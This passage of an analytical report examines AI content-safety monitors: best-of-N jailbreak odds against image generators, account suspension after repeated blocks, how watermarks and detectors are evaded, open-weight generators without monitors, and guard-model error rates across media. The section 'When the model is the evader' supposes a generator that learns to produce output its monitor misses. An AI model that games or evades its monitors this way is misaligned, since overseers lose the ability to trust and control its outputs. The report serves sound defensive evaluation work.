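People who fail once can try again. OpenAI's test of Images 2.5 Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of adversarial prompts. If every try had that chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 50 tries would be

1 − (1 − 0.0109)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.578 = 42%

The assumption of independence is doubtful, so the 42% estimate could be too high or too low. Some requests are much harder than others. Suppose that a tenth of requests succeed 10.9% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 1.09%, but after 50 tries at each request, only about 10% of requests have succeeded. On the other hand, a person who learns from each refusal could succeed more than 42% of the time.

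OpenAI's own results vary by policy area. Sunburst's rates for sexual content (0.52%) and wrongdoing (2.86%) would give a 23% and a 77% chance, respectively, of at least one success in 50 independent tries. But the original rates are consistent with one image out of 193 and seven out of 245, so chance may explain much of the gap.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better way to estimate the risk for text models. They let each harmful request have its own chance of success and assume that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of tries N, the share of requests that have succeeded at least once is approximately

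1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to fractions, and C doesn't depend on N. A small α means many requests have almost no chance of success, so further tries help slowly. Doubling the number of tries removes about a quarter of the remaining failures if α is 0.4, and half if α is 1.

From 100 tries per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. The researchers also found that one way of attacking GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a single-try test can rank the risks in the wrong order. Image services could run the same analysis, but OpenAI's published figures include only one outcome per prompt.

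### Counting blocks against an account

Repeated attempts to get an unsafe image produce a record of blocked prompts. In OpenAI's test of Sunburst, the safeguards blocked about 20 prompts for every unsafe image shown (21.9% versus 1.09%). At that rate, someone who made 50 attempts would be blocked about 11 times on average, and the service can suspend the account long before that.

If the service suspends an account at its kth block, the user succeeds only if an unsafe image gets through first. Safe images don't affect the outcome, so the chance is

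P = 1 − (21.9/(21.9 + 1.09))^k = 1 − 0.953^k

The last column of the table gives the risk for an innocent user who makes 1,000 images. It assumes that the service has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking each image, which is an invented figure.

| Account suspended after | Evader succeeds first | Innocent user suspended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 block | 5% | 63% |
| 3 blocks | 14% | 8% |
| 5 blocks | 22% | 0.4% |
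| 10 blocks | 38% | about 1 in 9 million |

Based on these numbers, five blocks would be a sensible limit, since it halves the evader's 42% and rarely hurts anyone else. But false alarms cluster in practice. A swimwear designer or a medical illustrator might get five false alarms in an afternoon, so a person should review the account before the service closes it.

OpenAI says it uses classifiers, abuse monitoring and expert reviewers to find sexual content involving children, and that reviewers look at content only after a classifier flags it. It bans the accounts involved, reports apparent abuse material to NCMEC, and concedes that even the most advanced systems "aren't foolproof". In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent NCMEC 75,027 reports covering 74,559 pieces of content. The same user or item can appear in several reports, so the number of reports isn't a count of offenders.

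Account review also has gaps. A banned user may return under another name, and a company that builds its app on OpenAI's models may send thousands of people's requests through one account.

### Files that have left the service

A user who has downloaded a picture can crop it, re-record it or alter its pixels in calculated ways, so even durable watermarks can fail. Classifiers that recognise AI-made pictures by their appearance are even easier to evade. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark of deliberately altered images from four generators, found that these classifiers remain highly vulnerable and that developers usually test them only against ordinary processing. *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free* (2025) tested earlier defences and found that almost all did no better than guessing. Its own method was more robust than the others in 46 of 48 tests.

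None of this weakens the check before delivery. If the monitor blocked the picture, the user has no file to alter.

### Generators without a monitor

Some developers publish a generator's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The user then decides whether a monitor runs.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares two image generators from 2022. OpenAI kept DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered prompts and images, and suspended suspicious users. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion's weights, with a safety checker that users could remove and terms of use that nobody could enforce. Variants of Stable Diffusion became common tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 for this at scale, although its filters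 were imperfect. OpenAI had also removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data, so the monitor can't account for the whole difference.

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 24,105 such images and videos from one 4chan board over 41 days. A commercial detector attributed 42.4% of the fully generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, Alibaba's open video model. The researchers saw only a few cases of people evading the safeguards of general-purpose hosted services.

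The study does not show that hosted monitors are nearly impossible to evade. People with an unmonitored generator have little reason to try to evade a monitor, and Grok, a hosted service, produced millions of sexualised images weeks before the study began.

For open models, the remaining defences are to keep explicit material out of the training data, train the model against misuse, and have the websites that distribute models remove abusive versions. People can get around all of these. Wan's developers reported filtering their data, but users can restore the model's ability to generate explicit material with further training. Most of the explicit models that forum members shared came through a single archive, and 63% of its models had been deleted from their original site at least once. Kamachee and colleagues argue that such obstacles still reduce harm because many people give up when something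 takes effort.

### When the model is the evader

Models, as well as people, might learn to get output past a monitor, even without anything like intent. If developers reward a generator during training whenever a monitor passes its output, the generator may learn to produce whatever that monitor misses. Researchers have studied this concern mainly in text.

Two of the protections above would then be much weaker. The generator sets every pixel and sound sample, which a hosted user can't do, so its output could contain small calculated changes. Suspending accounts wouldn't help, because the same generator serves every user. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to test the result.

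## Can the error rates for text, image, audio and video be compared?

Companies and researchers have published a fair number of error rates, but not enough to rank text, images, audio and video. The test closest to a like-for-like comparison covers models that judge users' requests. Most of them did about equally well on text, images and speech but far worse on video.

| Medium | System and date | Result | Test material | Who judged the truth | What the figure covers |
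|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anthropic's probe and classifier, 2026 | 0.05% of traffic flagged | Real traffic | Nobody | Both monitors together |
| Text | Same | 1 high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Attacks in a bounty programme | Language model with marking guides | Monitors and Claude's own refusals |
| Image | ChatGPT Images 2.0, standard mode, April 2026 | 87.3% recall | Adversarial prompts | Automated grader | One output monitor |
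| Image | Same | 96.1% recall | Same | Same | Output monitor and prompt filter |
| Image | OpenAI's moderation service for developers, 2026 | 68.6% recall, 93.4% precision (violence) | 1,500 pictures, most from prompts meant to produce harm | At least four people per picture | One classifier |
| Voice | GPT-4o's voice classifier, 2024 | 100% recall, 96% precision (English) | Preset, imitated and human voices | Not stated | One classifier |
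| Speech | Best *ToxicTone* classifier, 2025 | 63.5% recall, 64.9% precision | Mandarin clips from the web | At least four people per clip | One classifier |
| Video | Sora 2, September 2025 | 96.04% recall, 3.80% false positives (sexual content without a real person's likeness) | Adversarial prompts | Automated evaluation | Several output monitors |
| Video | SafeLens, 2026 | At least 79% recall, 20.5% false positives | 535 AI-generated videos | Labels from the SafeWatch dataset | One cascade |

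OpenAI's monitoring had higher recall for video (96%) than for images (87%), but these figures don't establish that it monitors video better. The image figure covers one monitor, the video figure covers several, and the prompts and policies also differed. Better performance on video would be odd, since a video monitor has to recognise everything an image monitor does and more.

### Why the figures don't give a ranking

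OpenAI's image and video results come from prompts meant to break its rules, while Anthropic's 0.05% comes from ordinary traffic. Results from Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, indicate how much the choice of prompts matters. They ran two open text monitors on 100 ordinary harmless prompts and 100 harmless prompts chosen because they look suspicious. The published differences imply that WildGuard blocked 13 of the ordinary prompts and 78 of the suspicious-looking ones, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 1 and 10. The choice of harmless prompts therefore changed the false positive rate by a factor of six to ten, although the smaller counts are too low to give a precise ratio.

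Graders also make mistakes, and these can account for much of a monitor's measured error rate when that rate is low. Suppose a test has 1,000 violative videos and 1,000 acceptable ones, and an automated grader wrongly marks 2% of the violative ones as acceptable. If the monitor correctly blocks those 20 videos, the test counts them as false alarms. Even a monitor that made no mistakes would then have a measured false positive rate of about 2%, half of Sora 2's published rate. Grader errors can also inflate measured recall, because a grader and a monitor built on similar models may overlook the same violations.

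Policies differ even between text monitors from one company. Anthropic's 0.05% figure applies only to weapons, while its classifiers for Fable 5 cover many more subjects.

Refusal rates for a whole system can also include refusals made by the generator rather than the monitor. Zhang and colleagues counted the monitor's fixed refusal message separately from the model's own refusals. In one comparison, which used 100 harmful requests presented as images, one system refused all 100 and another refused 91. The first system's monitor blocked 99 of them. The second system's monitor blocked none because it could only process text, so the model made all 91 refusals.

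### What Sora 2's rates would mean in real traffic

Suppose that one Sora 2 video in 1,000 contained forbidden sexual content and that OpenAI's test rates held in real use. The precision formula gives

precision = (0.9604 × 0.001) / (0.9604 × 0.001 + 0.0380 × 0.999) = 2.5%

Out of a million videos, the monitors would correctly block about 960 and wrongly block about 38,000.

This is probably too pessimistic, because most people's videos of dogs and birthday parties are much easier to judge than the acceptable videos in an adversarial test. If a share h of ordinary acceptable videos is as tricky as the ones in the test, the false positive rate in real use is

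f = h × f_tricky + (1 − h) × f_easy

If h is 5% and f_easy is 0.05%, both invented values, then f is 0.24% and precision rises to 29%, even though the monitors are the same.

Prompt filters bring precision back down because they stop some violative requests before there is a video to check. If the filters stopped three quarters of these requests, the base rate at the output monitor would be one in 4,000, and precision would be about 9%. OpenAI hasn't published h, f_easy or the base rate, so outsiders can't tell which of these figures is closest.

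Anthropic's 0.05% counts correct flags as well as mistakes, so it can't be compared directly with Sora 2's 3.80%, which counts only mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues obtained the 0.05% from a shadow deployment, a trial in which the monitors scored real traffic without acting on it. The comparable figure for Sora 2 is the share of all videos flagged, which would be 3.9% in the first calculation, or 78 times Anthropic's figure.

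A low flag rate doesn't guarantee high precision, though. If monitors flag 0.05% of exchanges but only one in 100,000 (0.001%) breaks the weapons policy, at least 98% of the flags are false. Anthropic's precision could then be lower than the pessimistic 2.5% for Sora 2. The base rate of one in 1,000 doesn't suit Anthropic's traffic, because requests for help with weapons are presumably much rarer, and because at that rate the monitors could catch at most half of the violations.

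### Models that judge all four media

Testing one model on every medium removes some of these differences. An omni-modal guard model is a single monitor that accepts text, images, audio and video. Separate teams built two such models, OmniGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni, on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Omni. The table gives the average F1 scores that their developers report for the 7-billion-parameter versions.

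| Medium | OmniGuard | GuardReasoner-Omni |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.2% | 82.0% |
| Image | 74.9% | 92.4% |
| Audio | 65.8% | 86.0% |
| Video | 81.4% | 81.2% |

OmniGuard does best on video and worst, by a wide margin, on audio, while GuardReasoner-Omni does worst on video and second best on audio. The audio rankings differ mostly because of the choice of test sets. Both models did about equally badly on MuTox, the collection of recorded human speech, but MuTox makes up half of OmniGuard's audio average and only about 15% of GuardReasoner-Omni's, which weights each test set by its size and includes several easier ones.

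The image averages have a similar problem. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 99.6% on SPA-VL, a large set of questions about pictures that was also a source of its training data. On the three sets of pictures without questions, it scored between 71% and 82%, close to OmniGuard's scores.

Zhu and colleagues also trained versions of their OmniGuard model with one medium left out. Accuracy and F1 on the missing medium fell by at most about five percentage points, so much of what the model learned about harm seems to apply across media.

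### The same requests in different media

*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) comes closer to a matched test. It converts each of 972 harmful items into 24 variations using text, pictures, sound and video. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used this and other collections to compare guard models with general models. It tested how well the models judge users' requests, so strictly speaking these are results for prompt filters.

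Each cell below gives recall on harmful requests, then the false positive rate on harmless ones. The last row is calculated from the published results for 11 models. It leaves out two models that can't accept video and two that flagged at least half of the blank videos, because high recall is uninformative when a model also flags blank videos.

| Model | Text | Image | Audio | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
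| OmniGuard-7B | 86%, 2% | 93%, 3% | 95%, 2% | 26%, 5% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 87%, 1% | 97%, 21% | 99%, 37% | 8%, 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92%, 9% | 95%, 2% | 93%, 3% | 31%, 14% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 89%, 1% | 96%, 1% | 89%, 2% | 65%, 2% |
| Average of 11 models | 88%, 4% | 93%, 6% | 93%, 8% | 31%, 13% |

The gap for video is far too large to be due to chance. Stricter thresholds for video don't explain it either, because video also had the highest average false positive rate. However, the false positive rates are only roughly comparable, because the harmless requests came from a different collection for each medium.

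GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 47% of the harmless video requests and only 8% of the harmful ones. The harmless requests paired a video with a written question, while the harmful ones were video alone, so the model may have been reacting to the format more than to the content. When the harmful videos came with text, its recall rose to 73%. Across all models that accept video, average recall was 42% for video alone, 76% for video with text and 93% for video with text and sound. The models seem to have difficulty mainly when the meaning is conveyed only by the images.

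However, these results may not apply to every kind of video. GuardReasoner-Omni scored an F1 of 97% on SafeWatch, though it had trained on videos from the same source. One possible explanation is that a fight is recognisable from a few frames, whereas a clip that stands in for a written request may be ambiguous even to a person. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models caught nearly all the requests that had been turned into still pictures.

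Accuracy was also lowest for video in a test of a different task, detecting whether AI made the content. *IVT-Guard* (2026) reports that one detector, trained on all three media, correctly classified 97.6% of text, 92.3% of images and 78.4% of videos from unfamiliar sources.

### Text and speech

The published pairs of text and speech results don't match as well as they seem to, although reading a text test aloud should allow a cleaner comparison. OmniGuard's developers tested it on WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts and answers, in writing and in synthetic speech. Accuracy was higher for text (92.4%, compared with 89.2% for speech), but F1 was higher for speech (87.8%, compared with 78.6% for text).

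Both can be true only if the two tests had different shares of harmful items. With F1 score F and error rate e, the share of items that the model correctly flags is

TP = F × e / (2 × (1 − F))

By this calculation, at least 14% of the written items and 39% of the spoken ones were harmful. Adding the largest possible number of misses raises these figures to 22% and 50%. WildGuardMix has separate labels for prompts and answers, so the researchers may have used one set of labels for text and the other for speech.

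GuardReasoner-Omni's results include a text set and an audio set that look better matched. Aegis 2.0 (text) and NVIDIA's Nemotron audio set each have 1,928 prompts and 813 answers in the test, which suggests that they have the same content, although the paper doesn't confirm it. On the prompts, GuardReasoner-Omni scored 86.5% for text and 80.3% for audio. The gap could arise because speech is harder or because the model had trained on Aegis 2.0 and not on the audio set. Qwen3-Omni, a general model without GuardReasoner-Omni's safety training, scored 80.3% for text and 82.4% for audio, so speech itself probably doesn't lower a good model's score much when the harm is in the words.

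Matched tests can include only harms that exist in every medium. Kang and colleagues argue that converting written prompts to speech adds hardly any of the difficulties specific to sound, such as a child's voice or a scream. Matched tests also leave out video violations that depend on the order of the frames. Tests that cover each medium separately miss harm that arises from a combination of media. In Wang and colleagues' tests, average recall was only 39% on pairs in which the text and the picture are harmless alone but harmful together.

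### What a fair comparison would publish

A fair comparison would apply one policy to the same set of violations, expressed in each medium, and report harms specific to sound or video separately. OpenAI is well placed to do this for biology because it has already compared its image monitor with its text monitors in that area, though it hasn't published the figures.

The same graders would have to judge every medium. People could label a random sample to measure the automated grader's errors and correct the published rates for them. Each monitor's results would also need to be reported separately from those of the prompt filter and the generator, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0.

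Before comparing recall, researchers should set each monitor's threshold to give the same false positive rate on ordinary traffic, say 0.1%. This would require a numerical score from each monitor, but most omni-modal guard models output only "safe" or "unsafe". Researchers would also have to agree on what to count, because a rate of 0.1% per chatbot answer is not equivalent to 0.1% per video or per hour of conversation. A rate per user per day might be easier to compare.

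Confidence intervals matter because the differences between good monitors are small. A test needs about 1,500 separate violating items in each medium to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 95% and 97% recall. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes more items, and even with 100,000 harmless ones, of which the monitor would flag about 100, the margin of error would be about a fifth of the rate.

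Base rates are the hardest figures to obtain, because someone has to find the violations that the monitor missed. In the first Sora 2 calculation, reviewers sampling unflagged videos at random would have to watch about 24,000 to find one violation. They could find misses faster by concentrating on videos that scored just below the threshold, then adjusting the estimate to account for that selection.

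Precision on real traffic is much easier to measure, because reviewers need to check only the items that the monitor flagged. A random sample of 400 flagged items would give the precision to within about five percentage points in any medium. None of the companies in the first table has published the precision of its live monitors.
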